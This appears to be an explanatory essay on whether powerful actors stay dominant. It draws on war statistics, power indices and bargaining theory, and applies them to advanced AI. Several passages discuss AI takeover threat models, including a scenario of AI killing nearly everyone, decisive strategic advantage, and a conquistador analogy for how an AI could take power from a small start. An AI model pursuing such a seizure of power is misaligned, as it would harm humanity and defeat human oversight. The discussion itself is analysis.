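# Do the most capable and best coordinated actors stay dominant? The historical record, the offence-defence balance and advanced AI

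## What it means to stay dominant, and why the question is asked

Dominance is a lasting ability to impose one's will on rivals. Historians, political scientists and people who think about the long-term future disagree about how secure it is. Some hold that whoever has the most resources and the best coordination can keep weaker adversaries in check more or less indefinitely, so what matters is who leads. Others answer that many strong actors in history have lost to weak ones, so a leader cannot be relied on to stay in control.

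In international relations, the argument goes back to Thucydides. His history of the war between Athens and Sparta is the usual starting point for realism, the school that explains world politics chiefly by the distribution of power among states. In *How the Weak Win Wars* (2005), the political scientist Ivan Arreguin-Toft agrees with realists that power is useful, because enough of it can make up for poor leadership or bad luck. But he asks why strong states have lost nearly 30 percent of the wars since 1800 in which they outmatched their opponents by at least five to one.

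The same argument now recurs in writing on artificial intelligence. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, a leading AI developer, imagines one country's military in sole control of very powerful AI and likens its wars with everyone else to a war between humans and mice. In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, criticises a well-known scenario in which a superhuman AI kills nearly everyone by 2030. He objects that the leading AI in the story gains enormous powers while everybody else's defences stay roughly where they were. But he concedes that defence is unrealistic where one actor gets very far ahead, which is the situation Amodei describes. The two disagree about how wide the gap is likely to be, and whether to widen it in favour of the right side or keep it narrow for everyone.

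### Three outcomes that come apart

People disagree partly because they have different results in mind. Staying dominant may mean winning a war, keeping first rank among rivals for decades, or preventing weaker actors from doing serious harm. History has examples of each without the others.

Britain won both world wars but did not keep its rank. It entered the first with the largest empire in the world and came out of the second far behind the United States, and within about twenty years most of the empire was gone. The United States lost the Vietnam War to a much weaker opponent but remained one of two superpowers, and later became the only one. The Soviet Union lost to the Afghan mujahideen and ceased to exist less than three years after its last troops left, though few historians would attribute the collapse to that war alone. In September 2001 the United States had no military equal,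 but that did not stop nineteen al-Qaeda hijackers from killing nearly 3,000 people in a morning. Al-Qaeda had no prospect of taking America's place in the world.

Staying dominant also leaves more room for failure than preventing attacks does, if the attack is bad enough. A state can lose several wars far from home and keep its rank, because its stakes are limited and its cities and factories stay intact. But Amodei writes that the motive to kill as many people as possible with a biological weapon "only has to materialize once". A record of wars won and lost is therefore fairly weak evidence about who will lead in fifty years, and a long period of leadership is even weaker evidence that the leader can stop every dangerous group.

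### Four sources of strength

"Strength", like "victory", is a loose term. An actor's strength may come from material resources, skill, coordination or technology, and people who argue about dominance often credit one of these for results that came from another.

Material resources are countable things such as people, troops, output and military spending. Arreguin-Toft uses a deliberately crude measure, material power, which is a state's population multiplied by the size of its armed forces. He then halves the stronger side's figure because great powers usually have commitments elsewhere. A state with five times the population and twice the soldiers of its opponent has a raw advantage of ten to one, which he counts as five to one. A state is "strong" or "weak" only relative to a particular opponent. In his example, Italy in 1935 was weak compared with the Soviet Union and strong compared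 with Ethiopia.

Skill, or intelligence, is the quality of the decisions a side makes with what it has. Amodei's example is a "virtual Bismarck", an AI that advises a government on diplomacy, military strategy and research. Coordination is the degree to which the members of a side act on one plan. It is easy to overlook because a table of resources treats each state as a single actor, which no state is. Autocrats now need people to carry out their orders, and Amodei points out that there are often limits to how inhumane people are willing to be. AI that did the same work would remove that check, so the ruler's side would become better coordinated even if it had no more soldiers than before.

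Technology means the tools and methods a side has. Arreguin-Toft says it multiplies or divides power but is not power itself. That seems right for rifles but is less obviously right for AI, which could do the work of people and so add to power directly.

The Spanish conquest of Mexico shows how hard the four are to separate. Hernán Cortés landed in 1519 with several hundred men and brought down the Aztec Empire in about two years. Daniel Kokotajlo, in *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors* (2020), a short talk on whether an AI could take power from a small beginning, argues that Spanish technology was better but not overwhelmingly so. The firearms took two minutes to reload, the soldiers fought mostly with swords, and many of them gave up their metal armour for Aztec cloth. Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote the scenario that Buterin criticises, gives much of the credit to tactics and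 to the allies each victory brought for the next battle. By his figure, native allies made up 98 percent of Cortés's army. The war looks like a small, skilled side beating a large one if one counts the forces at the landing, and like a large coalition beating an empire with many enemies if one counts them after the allies had joined.

Even people who put intelligence first accept that other factors matter. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition between the United States and China, calls the capability of AI models the most important front but says it is not sufficient. A country with slightly weaker models could come out ahead by adopting them faster at home and spreading them more widely abroad. The paper also lists resilience, a country's ability to stay politically stable through the economic upheaval. That ability depends largely on coordination.

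### The offence-defence balance and decisive strategic advantage

How much a given amount of strength helps an actor depends on the offence-defence balance, which is how easy it is to attack successfully compared with defending, for a given kind of conflict, objective and pair of actors. Theorists have also defined the balance formally. *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019), for example, bases its definition on how much the attacker and defender each invest.

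The balance between attack and defence depends on the kind of conflict. Amodei thinks attack has the advantage in biology, because a pathogen spreads on its own while defenders must quickly organise detection, vaccination and treatment for huge numbers of people. He sees at least some hope that defence could keep up in computer security. Buterin is more optimistic about both. He estimates that cleaner air, rapid testing and stronger immune systems could together cut the spread of airborne diseases by a factor of 10 to 20, but that figure comes from multiplying three rough guesses (4, 3 and 1.5), and nobody has measured it.

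A technology that favours offence helps whoever attacks, whether strong or weak. It lets a strong state overrun its neighbours, which brings dominance closer. It also lets a small group hurt a strong state, which makes dominance worth less to that state. Easy defence would protect weak states from conquest and strong states from terrorists.

The other term, decisive strategic advantage, comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. It means a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination, so that its holder could take and keep control over all rivals. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom asks whether the first project to build a machine far more intelligent than people would leave all its competitors behind.

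*Decisive strategic advantage*, a reference entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, cautions that such an advantage is relative to its time. A technology that would have let someone dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. It also cautions that dominating the world may be much harder than destroying it, because the holder of the advantage may have to be safe from every attack that anyone can mount, then or later. An attacker that destroyed civilisation and itself would not have had a decisive strategic advantage.

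The American monopoly on atomic weapons, from 1945 to 1949, is a natural historical candidate for dominance. It gave the United States a power to destroy cities that no rival could match. It is much more doubtful that the United States could have kept the Soviet Union subdued, since the Soviets had just survived losing much of their western territory and millions of soldiers to Germany.

### The Correlates of War data

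To work out how often the strong win, we need a list of wars and a measure of strength. Much of the quantitative research takes both from the Correlates of War project, which the political scientist J. David Singer founded at the University of Michigan in 1963. *Correlates of War Project* (Singer and Small, 1994) covers the wars from 1816 to 1992 in which at least one recognised state took part. Researchers commonly require 1,000 battle deaths a year before they call a conflict a war. Correlates of War has a separate data set for lesser confrontations between 1816 and 2014, in which one state threatened, displayed or used force against another.

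The measure of strength comes from Correlates of War's *National Material Capabilities (v7.0)*, which has annual figures for every recognised state from 1816 to 2022. There are six indicators. Two describe a state's people (how many there are, and how many live in cities), two its industry (the iron and steel it makes and the energy it uses), and two its military (the number of soldiers and the money spent on them and their equipment). From these the project computes the Composite Index of National Capability, or CINC. For each indicator one divides the state's figure by the world total for that year, and then one averages the six shares:

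CINC = (sum of the state's six world shares) ÷ 6

Suppose a state has 6 percent of the world's people, 8 percent of its city dwellers, 30 percent of its iron and steel, 25 percent of its energy use, 10 percent of its soldiers and 35 percent of its military spending. These six shares average 19 percent, so the state's CINC is 0.19. A state would score 1 only if it had the world's entire total on all six measures. According to *cow_nmc*, part of the documentation for the peacesciencer software package, which handles these data, the United States had the highest score on record in 1945, the year it and Britain won the Second World War.

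The project behind the index warns that the quality of its figures varies greatly from state to state and year to year, and that quirks in each indicator limit comparison over time. A typing error once listed Russia as having about 15.2 million soldiers in 2000 instead of about one million, which raised its score from 0.05 to 0.11.

The choice of indicators is a deeper problem. Three of the six count people, so a populous poor country can score higher than a smaller rich one. None covers nuclear weapons or advanced computer chips. CINC measures material resources, and it reflects skill and coordination only to the extent that they have already produced steel, energy use or troops. When a state with a high score loses a war, the reason may be something the index omits, or how much each side cared about the result.

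### Why the question matters for advanced AI

Many hopes and fears about advanced AI depend on whether a leading developer, state or coalition could contain the others. Amodei hopes that the United States and its democratic allies could use predominance in AI to hold autocracies in check, and he fears the Chinese Communist Party gaining the same predominance. Anthropic wants democracies to lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months, though it also says that the contest has no finish line. The company competes with the Chinese laboratories that its proposals would slow down. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) describe a world in which rivals would sabotage any state's aggressive bid for AI dominance, and also worry that widely available AI hackers and virologists would help rogue actors cause a catastrophe. Vitalik Buterin sees a single leader as itself the danger, because nobody would have countermeasures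 left if its AI turned out to have the wrong aims.

Five views about what decides such contests recur in this literature, and most writers hold some mixture of them.

- The side with more resources usually wins, because enough quantity makes up for most other failings.
- Weaker sides win too often for strength to be a guarantee, especially when they care more about the outcome or fight in a way the stronger side handles badly.
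- Skill and coordination count for more than size, so a small and well-led group can defeat a large one and then put the loser's resources to its own use.
- A lead provokes opposition and wears away, as rivals arm themselves, form alliances and copy whatever gave the leader its edge.
- The ease of attack compared with defence decides who can conquer, who can hold out and how much damage the losers can still do.

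## The view that the side with more resources usually wins

A side with more people, factories and money can obtain more of nearly everything that helps to win a war, and it can recover from more mistakes. Japan began the Pacific war in December 1941 with six fleet aircraft carriers against America's three in that ocean, and it put most of the American battleships there out of action in one morning. But in 1944 the United States, which was also fighting Germany, built about 96,000 aircraft, while Japan built about 28,000. Japan would probably have lost the war even if it had won several more battles.

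A rich state can also train officers, fund laboratories, pay allies and copy what a rival invents, so over decades richer states tend to gain better skills and technology. The view that the side with more resources usually wins is about averages and long contests. It allows for weaker sides winning some wars, particularly wars the stronger side barely cares about. Testing it requires deciding what counts as a resource, and the usual measures are not very good.

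### Gross and net resources

The two most common measures are CINC and gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything a country produces in a year. Both are gross measures, which count what a country has or makes but not the cost of keeping the country going. The political scientist Michael Beckley argues in *The Power of Nations* (2018) that this makes them misleading, especially for poor, populous countries such as China. He proposes comparing countries' net resources, which are their assets minus their liabilities.

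Beckley deducts three costs. Production costs are the materials a country uses up and the damage it does, such as pollution, in making goods and weapons. Welfare costs are what it spends on keeping its people alive and well, including food, health care and schooling. Security costs are what it spends on policing and protecting its people. GDP counts much of this spending as output. If a factory poisons a river and a second firm cleans it up, both add to GDP. CINC has a similar fault, since a hungry farmer raises his country's score even if the state has to feed him.

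Suppose Country A has 500 million people and a GDP of $2 trillion, or $4,000 per person. Country B has 50 million people and a GDP of $1.5 trillion, or $30,000 per person. Each country spends a tenth of its GDP on production costs, $2,500 per person on welfare and $500 per person on internal security.

| Billions of dollars | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| GDP | 2,000 | 1,500 |
| Production costs | 200 | 150 |
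| Welfare costs | 1,250 | 125 |
| Security costs | 250 | 25 |
| Net resources | 300 | 1,200 |

Country A leads by a third on GDP, but B has four times as much left to spend on a contest with A.

Nobody has figures for these costs going back two centuries, so Beckley uses a stand-in for which historical estimates exist, GDP multiplied by GDP per head. GDP represents the size of a country's economy, and GDP per head represents its efficiency, because a country that produces little per person has to spend most of its output on its people's needs. The product equals GDP squared divided by population, so if two countries have the same GDP, the one with twice the people gets half the score. In the example, B comes out 5.6 times as strong as A, somewhat more than the full subtraction gives.

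The stand-in can give odd results. If a state annexes a poor province that adds 10 percent to its GDP and 50 percent to its population, its score falls by about a fifth. That makes sense if the state has to feed and garrison the province, but not if the province pays tribute. Anders, Fariss and Markowitz (2020) proposed a more literal subtraction, which *The Balance of Power and War*, an online teaching text, describes as GDP minus the minimum needed to keep the population alive. If that minimum were the $2,500 a person in the example, B's lead would shrink to 1.8 to one. The methods that deduct something for subsistence all put B ahead, but by very different margins.

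Beckley tested his measure, GDP multiplied by GDP per head, on wars and disputes from 1816 to 2010. The side that was ahead on this measure won more often than the side that was ahead on GDP or CINC. He also followed several long rivalries in which the gross and net measures rank the two sides differently, including the one between Britain and China from 1839 to 1911.

For much of that period China had a larger economy than Britain and many times its population, but it lost the Opium War of 1839–42 and gave up Hong Kong. In 1860, during the Second Opium War, a British and French force of fewer than 20,000 men took Beijing. The Qing government had few resources left to fight foreign enemies because it had to feed and police hundreds of millions of people and was also fighting the Taiping rebellion, which killed perhaps 20 million of them.

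Britain also had steamships and better guns, so the case doesn't isolate the effect of surplus resources. Countries with a high GDP per head usually also have better technology, more schooling and a more competent government, which may partly explain why Beckley's measure predicts winners. His results are good evidence against measuring power by population and steel output, but weaker evidence that surplus resources themselves, rather than whatever made a country rich, decide wars.

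### How well the indices predict

Most statistical work on conflict has used a simpler comparison, the capability ratio, which is one side's CINC divided by the sum of both sides'. A state with a CINC of 0.19 facing one with 0.01 has a ratio of 0.95. Carroll and Kenkel (2019), in *Prediction, Proxies, and Power*, found that the ratio is barely better than random guessing at predicting how militarised disputes end, so a ratio of 0.95 does not mean a 95 percent chance of winning.

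This result is surprising if resources matter as much as advocates of this view think. It could mean that material strength has little effect, or that the ratio measures strength badly. To find out, Carroll and Kenkel applied machine-learning models to the data behind CINC. Instead of averaging the six indicators, they entered them separately and used the models to estimate how much each indicator counts and in what combinations. The resulting Dispute Outcome Expectations (DOE) score gives the probability of each outcome for a particular pair of states. It predicts outcomes an order of magnitude better than the ratio does.

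Much of CINC's failure therefore comes from averaging. Steel production, troop numbers and urban population contain a fair amount of information about who will prevail, but CINC loses most of it by giving them equal weight in every decade and against every opponent. This doesn't show that resources decide most disputes. CINC improves on guessing so little that even a tenfold larger improvement may still be modest. Most militarised disputes also end without a winner, and a measure that predicts winners fairly well may be poor at predicting whether there will be one.

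Beckley objects to using the DOE score to explain outcomes. The score's models use whatever combination of indicators best matched the results of past disputes, so it is partly circular to say that states with high scores win because they are strong. The score works better as a control, when a researcher studying something else, such as alliances, wants to hold relative power constant. Carroll and Kenkel substituted it for the usual measure in 18 existing analyses, and it generally improved the fit, including on data that had not been used to fit the models.

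Mark Souva's *Material military power* (2023) makes a different criticism of the usual measures, that they mostly record what a state could turn into military power. His own measure covers 1865 to 2019 and counts mainly weapons: major naval, air and land systems, nuclear weapons and ballistic missiles. This is more useful for judging a short war. In a long war the initial stock of weapons matters less, because both sides use it up and have to replace it. In 1941, for example, a count of weapons would have captured Japan's lead in carriers but not the weakness of its industry, which a count of resources would have shown.

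Adding up allies' resources creates another error. *The Effective Power of Military Coalitions* argues that a coalition's power also depends on how hard its members try. Each member is tempted to let the others do the fighting, and partners compete with one another, so their joint power is not the sum of their separate powers. A coalition's three-to-one advantage in total resources includes everything its members could contribute, and they may contribute much less.

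An older study, Zeev Maoz's *Resolve, Capabilities, and the Outcomes of Interstate Disputes* (1983), goes further against the resource view. It examined 164 serious disputes and found that outcomes were related to resolve, meaning the losses a side will accept to get its way, and not to capability. This may again be partly because the measure of capability was crude. But strength could also matter a great deal and still seem not to matter in a list of disputes.

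### Quarrels that end without a war

In the autumn of 1939 the Soviet Union demanded military bases from Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania, and all three agreed. In June 1940 they accepted Soviet ultimatums, and by August they had lost their independence. Finland refused similar demands and fought. It lost about a tenth of its territory but stayed independent. A list of wars with at least 1,000 battle deaths includes the war with Finland but leaves out the other three cases. Yet the Soviet Union got more from those three countries than from Finland, and got it because it was so much stronger.

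The political scientist James Fearon explains the theory behind such cases in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). Both sides lose something by fighting, so both would be better off if they could agree beforehand on roughly what the war would have decided. He imagines two states dividing $100. Either can start a war, which costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of taking the whole sum. Fighting is therefore worth $30 to each on average (half of $100, less $20), and both would prefer any split that gives each of them more than $30.

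In general, let *p* be the chance that state A wins, and let *c*A and *c*B be the costs of war to A and B as shares of the stake. If neither side likes or dislikes risk for its own sake, both prefer peace whenever A's share falls between

*p* − *c*A and *p* + *c*B

If A is stronger, with a 70 percent chance of winning, war is worth $50 to A and only $10 to B. A's share in an acceptable settlement then runs from $50 to $90, compared with $30 to $70 before, so A gains $20 without fighting. The range is still $40 wide because its width is the sum of the two sides' costs, which does not depend on *p* (unless the range reaches the end of the stake). In this simple version, greater strength changes how the stake is divided but not how much room there is for a peaceful deal.

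Fearon assumes that the states can divide the stake and that their leaders don't enjoy gambling with the survival of the state, though he allows that Hitler may have been an exception. Under those assumptions, something else must explain why wars happen. One possible explanation is that the states disagree about their relative strength. If both sides are sure they will win, each values war at $80 and no division of $100 will satisfy both. Rational leaders could disagree like this if each knew things the other did not, such as its own battle plans or its public's patience. They cannot settle the disagreement by telling each other, because each has a reason to exaggerate its strength. A second possible explanation is that one side cannot be trusted to keep a bargain later, for instance because it is growing stronger and will soon be able to demand more.

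The strong side's win rate in actual wars can differ from the rate it would have if every dispute were fought. Both sides can see the factories and the number of soldiers and take them into account in a deal, so the disputes that turn into wars will more often be those in which other factors mattered. Suppose there are 100 disputes between strong and weak states, and the strong side would win 90 if all were fought. In 80, the weak side knows it would lose and gives way. The other 20 lead to war, and each side wins ten. A historian who counts only the wars will find that the strong side wins half the time, although it would win 90 percent of all the disputes. Arreguin-Toft's figure of nearly 30 percent losses for the strong may contain an error of this kind, and nobody knows how large it is.

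Selection can also bias the record in the other direction. Strong states choose their wars too, and if they avoid the weak opponents who would give them the most trouble, the wars that are fought will overstate the value of strength. Selection therefore doesn't prove that resources decide wars, but it does give defenders of the resource view a fair reply to lists of wars that the weaker side won.

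Fearon (1994), in *Signaling versus the Balance of Power and Interests*, had already tested an argument of this kind on crises. In his model, a challenger decides whether to threaten, the defender decides whether to answer with its own threat, the challenger then decides whether to go ahead, and the defender decides whether to fight. Leaders who make a show of force and then back down lose standing with their public at home. If each side knew how willing the other was to fight, the defender's threat would always fail, because a challenger who was going to back down would never have made the first threat.

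With some uncertainty added, the model predicts, counterintuitively, that a defender's threats in a crisis should fail more often when the defender plainly cares about the country under threat, because only a very determined challenger will start such a crisis. Fearon also predicted that threats by militarily stronger defenders would succeed more often, but mainly because challengers confront strong states over things those states may not care much about, and back down when a state turns out to care.

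He checked this against 58 cases since 1885, collected by Paul Huth and Bruce Russett, in which a defender tried to protect a third state from attack. The data mostly fitted, except for one variable. The sample is small, but it suggests how a result like Maoz's could arise. Visible strength and resolve had already influenced who picked a fight, leaving the crisis to test the resolve that nobody could see. As Fearon pointed out in *Selection Effects and Deterrence* (2002), this difficulty can arise whenever the people who decide whether a case happens also influence how it ends, which covers most of political history.

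Carroll and Kenkel's work also gives some support to the bargaining view. Using the DOE score, they repeated an earlier study of how power and the existing division of benefits affect the chance of conflict. Contrary to that study, they found that conflict is always most likely when the state with the fewest benefits has a preponderance of power. This is roughly what one would expect if states fight, or threaten to, when the division of benefits no longer matches their strength. If so, strength would matter a great deal in world politics, and much of its effect would appear in borders, trade terms and concessions.

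### Strength at a distance

All these measures describe a state's strength at home, but states often fight elsewhere. An army far from home needs ships, fuel and bases, and has to leave soldiers behind to guard the route. In *Conflict and Defense* (1962), the economist Kenneth Boulding called this decline in power with distance the loss-of-strength gradient.

Suppose a strong state has 100 units of strength at home and a weak one has 40. Their capitals are 8,000 kilometres apart, and each state loses 8 units for every 1,000 kilometres its army travels. The strong state's army would reach the weak state's capital with 36 units and face 40. The weak state's army would run out of strength after 5,000 kilometres, so neither state can conquer the other. If better ships and railways cut the loss to 4 units per 1,000 kilometres, the strong state arrives with 68 and probably wins.

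The Falklands War of 1982 illustrates how distance makes fighting harder. To bomb the airfield at Port Stanley from its nearest usable base, on Ascension Island, Britain needed eleven tanker aircraft to refuel a single bomber, and one bomb hit the runway. Argentina's own bases were a few hundred kilometres from the islands. Britain still won despite the distance, but the war was much closer than a comparison of the two countries' resources would suggest.

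Researchers still disagree about whether states are more likely to fight when they are evenly matched or when one is far stronger. *Power, Parity, and Place* (2025) argues that studies that ignore the gradient fail to capture the two sides' relative power. In the invented example, a researcher who compared the states' strength at home would classify the war as one between unequal sides, even though the armies that met were almost equal, and would record a win by the weaker state as an upset.

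States partly choose how far their military power reaches. In the replication data for *Power, Proximity, and Democracy*, Markowitz and Fariss test the idea that only some powerful states project military force around the world because only some face strong competition. They measure competition from where other states are, how much economic power those states have and how compatible their interests are. A rich state with weak or friendly neighbours may never build the ships and bases that distant wars require. It can then do less abroad than its resources suggest, at least until it has had time to build them.

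The gradient also depends on what the strong side is trying to do. A ballistic missile can destroy a city on another continent about as thoroughly as one next door, but governing that distant city requires stationing soldiers and officials there and getting food and pay to them every month.

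## The view that weaker sides win too often for strength to be a guarantee

Great powers have most often lost to weak opponents when they tried to rule a distant country, or to choose its rulers, and its people fought back. France lost Algeria this way, the United States lost Vietnam, and both the Soviet Union and the United States gave up in Afghanistan. People who doubt that strength is a guarantee usually start from these wars. But famous defeats are a biased sample, because victories over weak opponents tend to be forgotten. Few people outside India have heard of Britain's capture of Bharatpur in 1826, and Britain alone fought dozens of small wars like it.

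### How often the weak side wins

The best-known count, in Arreguin-Toft's 2005 book, covers 200 asymmetric conflicts between 1800 and 2003. The strong side won 71.5 percent of them, but the weak side's share of wins rose from 11.8 percent between 1800 and 1849 to 51.2 percent between 1950 and 1999.

The win rates above come from the book, and the figures on strategy below come from Arreguin-Toft's 2001 article of the same title. The article uses a slightly shorter list of 197 wars, which stops in 1998, and prints the full list with his classification of each war.

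Arreguin-Toft's threshold of five to one is lower than it sounds, because he multiplies population by troops. A state with slightly more than three times its opponent's people and soldiers reaches it, even after he halves the stronger side's figure. In 1965 the United States had about ten times as many people as North Vietnam (194 million against 19 million) and ten times as many soldiers (2.5 million against 256,000). Multiplying these ratios gives about 100 to one, which becomes 53 to one after he halves it and allows for allies.

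The measure ignores wealth, so the list includes some strange upsets. It records the Second Opium War as a failure for the strong side, which must mean China. It treats Japan's victory over China in 1895 and Israel's over its Arab neighbours in 1967 the same way. Few people would call Britain and France the underdogs in 1860, and Britain was already ahead of China on Beckley's measure, which accounts for income per head.

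Arreguin-Toft also counts stalemates and unfinished wars as losses for the strong side. The Korean War ended close to the line where it began, so it counts as a success for the weak side. The strong side failed to win 23 of the 44 wars since 1950 for which the article lists an outcome. Four of the 23 were more or less draws: Korea, the 1965 war over Kashmir, the fighting between Israel and Egypt in 1969–70, and the border clashes between China and Vietnam in the 1980s. Leaving them out lowers the weak side's share only from 52 percent to 48.

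The trend is therefore probably real, though the exact figures depend on some debatable choices. Researchers have tried to explain why strong states lose at all and why they came to lose more often.

### Unequal resolve

Mack (1975), in *Why Big Nations Lose Small Wars*, thought the outcome of such wars depended on how much each side had at stake. France had controlled Indochina for more than sixty years with a locally based army of about 15,000, but by 1954 it had nearly 200,000 soldiers there and had to concede defeat. The United States later sent half a million soldiers to Vietnam and also withdrew.

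The insurgents in these wars could not invade France or the United States, so those countries fought limited wars in which their survival was never in question. For the weaker side, the war was total, as it was for the Vietnamese, who faced an occupying army.

A government fighting for its country's survival can conscript people, raise taxes and put off elections, as Britain did in the Second World War. In a limited war, the money and soldiers have other uses, and voters or rival politicians start to ask what the country is gaining. At the peak in 1968, American troops in Vietnam amounted to less than a quarter of one percent of the American population. The United States had many more people to send, but domestic politics prevented it. After that year's Tet offensive, in which the communists suffered enormous losses, Washington refused the army's request for reinforcements for the first time.

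The insurgents therefore had to survive and keep the war expensive. Mack quotes Henry Kissinger's remark that "the guerrilla wins if he does not lose". If an occupying army spreads out to control territory, its small units are open to attack, but if it concentrates its forces, it leaves the rest of the country to the guerrillas. Bringing in more troops can solve this problem, but it adds to the trouble at home.

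Algeria is an extreme example of a weaker side winning. When the rebellion began in 1954, François Mitterrand, then interior minister, said that "the only negotiation is war". France eventually sent 400,000 soldiers. In 1957 it destroyed the rebels' network in Algiers, partly by torture, and the rebels never regained the military initiative. Yet by 1962 Charles de Gaulle had granted all their original demands, with the support of most French people.

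Mack's evidence consists of case histories, mainly of wars that the insurgents won, so it can't show how often unequal resolve produces this result. But later events tested one part of his argument. Some writers thought that only democracies were vulnerable to this kind of pressure, because dictatorships could suppress dissent. Mack replied that dictatorships would have the same quarrels inside their ruling elites, and he discussed Portugal, which was then fighting rebels in Angola, Mozambique and Guinea-Bissau. He had finished the article before April 1974, when Portuguese officers overthrew their government, largely because of those wars. All three colonies were independent by the end of 1975.

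Arreguin-Toft objects that a side's power is a poor guide to its resolve. Before the South African War of 1899–1902, British leaders convinced themselves that their hold on India depended on controlling the Cape, and therefore on defeating two small Boer republics. American leaders came to believe that their credibility everywhere depended on South Vietnam. He argues that they limited the war there mainly because they feared China would intervene, not because they cared little about the result.

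He also points out that unequal resolve doesn't explain the trend. If a large advantage in power makes the strong side care less, it should have done so in 1840 as well as in 1960. Mack partly answers this by arguing that the colonial wars of the nineteenth century ended before opposition at home had time to grow, but that doesn't explain why later wars took longer.

Resolve is also difficult to observe before one side gives up. If the only evidence that a state lacked resolve is that it withdrew, the theory can explain any withdrawal afterwards but cannot predict one. The strong side also chooses many of these wars, and this selection can distort any comparison of how much the two sides cared.

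### Opposed strategies

Arreguin-Toft's own theory is that the result depends on whether the two sides use the same kind of strategy, direct or indirect. A direct strategy targets the enemy's armed forces to destroy its capacity to fight, while an indirect strategy targets its will to fight. A weak defender can fight directly, by holding cities and borders with regular troops, or indirectly, through guerrilla warfare. A strong attacker can launch a conventional offensive, which is direct, or use the indirect strategy he calls barbarism. This is the systematic violation of the laws of war, which includes killing civilians, putting them in concentration camps and bombing cities with no military value.

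| | Weak side defends directly | Weak side fights as guerrillas |
|---|---|---|
| Strong side attacks directly | Strong side wins | Weak side wins |
| Strong side uses barbarism | Weak side wins | Strong side wins |

When both sides use regular armies, the weaker side has no protection from the other's strength, and the war is usually short. Guerrillas avoid battle and give up territory to gain time, which lets the political pressures Mack describes build up. Bombing a country that defends itself conventionally also takes time, and tends to make its people more determined, as German bombing did in London.

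Barbarism can work against guerrillas because they depend on civilians for food, recruits and information, and on rough country for shelter. In the Murid War of 1830–59, Russian columns suffered badly in the beech forests of Chechnya until the Russians cut down the trees and brought up heavy artillery. In South Africa, Britain put Boer families in camps, where as many as 28,000 women and children died. Arreguin-Toft does not recommend barbarism, which he thinks sometimes wins the war but always backfires if the aim is lasting political control, as in Algeria.

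In his data, strong sides won 76 percent of the wars in which both sides used the same approach, but weak sides won 63 percent of the wars in which the two sides used opposite approaches. Opposite-approach wars also lasted longer, as the theory predicts, averaging 4.9 years compared with 2.7 for the others. The pattern also held when the weak side had no outside support.

However, the 63 percent represents only 14 of 22 wars. The classification may also partly reflect the result it is meant to explain, because Arreguin-Toft usually classifies wars in which the strategies changed by their final phase. A strong state that keeps trying until it finds a method that works is counted as winning a same-approach war, while one that gives up earlier is counted as losing an opposite-approach war. Britain's victory over the Boers is classified as a same-approach win for this reason.

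He replies that classifying each war as one type makes the test harder for his theory to pass, because it hides the strong side's earlier failures. The relationship is stronger when he counts the phases of each war separately. Weak sides won 78 percent of the phases in which the two sides took opposite approaches and 23 percent of the others.

His main case is Vietnam, which he divides into four overlapping contests.

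- From 1965 to 1968 the United States bombed North Vietnam to break its will. The North defended itself with fighters, radar and missiles, and the bombing failed.
- In battles between regular units, American forces won so consistently that the North moved more of its effort into guerrilla warfare.
- American units with heavy artillery and air support then hunted guerrillas in the South. They killed many civilians and lost ground politically.
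- The Phoenix programme, which targeted the guerrillas' leaders and which Arreguin-Toft counts as mild barbarism, did severe damage to their organisation.

The United States won the two contests in which the approaches matched and lost the two in which they differed. This fits the theory well, but the person who divided the war into these contests also devised the theory. In his account, American forces had defeated the North militarily by 1969, but too slowly for a public that had expected a quick victory.

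The article classifies the Vietnam War as a whole inconsistently. A footnote describes it as an opposite-approach war, but the list of cases has it as a same-approach war, along with Algeria and the Soviet war in Afghanistan. On the list's classification, three of the best-known defeats of the strong by the weak count against the theory. If all three moved to the other group, weak sides would have won 17 of 25 opposite-approach wars, or 68 percent, and the results would fit the theory slightly better.

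### How much of the trend strategy explains

Arreguin-Toft thinks his theory also explains why strong sides began to lose more often. After 1945 the United States, its European allies and the Soviet Union built armies for fast tank warfare in Europe. Rebels in Algeria, Malaya, Cuba and elsewhere copied the guerrilla methods that Mao Zedong had used in China. Wars between the two kinds of force therefore became more common.

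A simple calculation, which does not appear in Arreguin-Toft's work, gives an idea of how much this could explain. Suppose that weak sides always win 24 percent of same-approach wars and 63 percent of opposite-approach wars. If *s* is the share of wars with opposite approaches, the share that weak sides win overall is

0.24 × (1 − *s*) + 0.63 × *s*

| Period | Opposite-approach wars | Weak-side wins if only strategy changed | Actual weak-side wins |
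|---|---|---|---|
| 1800–49 | 5.9% | 26% | 11.8% |
| 1850–99 | 10.1% | 28% | 20.5% |
| 1900–49 | 16.1% | 30% | 34.9% |
| 1950–99 | 22.2% | 33% | 51.2% |

The change in strategies accounts for only about 6 of the 39 percentage points by which weak sides' win rate rose. Strategy alone would explain the win rate in the last period only if about 70 percent of the wars had been opposite-approach wars. The formula also cannot produce a win rate below 24 percent, but weak sides won only about 12 percent of wars in the early nineteenth century.

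Most of the increase came from wars in which the two sides fought in the same way. In the article's list, weak sides won two of about 30 such wars between 1800 and 1849, and won or drew 12 of 30 after 1950. Reclassifying Vietnam, Algeria and Afghanistan would still leave the later figure at nine of 27. Strong states had become worse at the kind of war they should win according to the theory. Strategy may help explain who wins a particular war, but something else must explain most of the trend.

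### Armies that know less about the people around them

Jason Lyall and Isaiah Wilson offered another explanation in 2009. They studied 286 insurgencies between 1800 and 2005 and found that governments and occupiers won about 81 percent of them before the First World War and 40 percent afterwards. They attributed the change mainly to mechanisation, in which armies replaced soldiers on foot and horseback with soldiers in vehicles.

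Mehrl (2023), in *Rage and the Machines?*, sets out the reasoning. Mechanised units need fuel and spare parts from outside, so they don't depend on local people for supplies. They live on large, isolated bases and leave them in armoured vehicles. They are safer there, but they meet few civilians and learn little about who supports the insurgents. They must then either punish whole villages, which drives people towards the rebels, or leave the rebels alone. An army that bought or seized its food locally was often brutal too, but it knew more about the population. (AI surveillance might give a modern army some of that knowledge back.)

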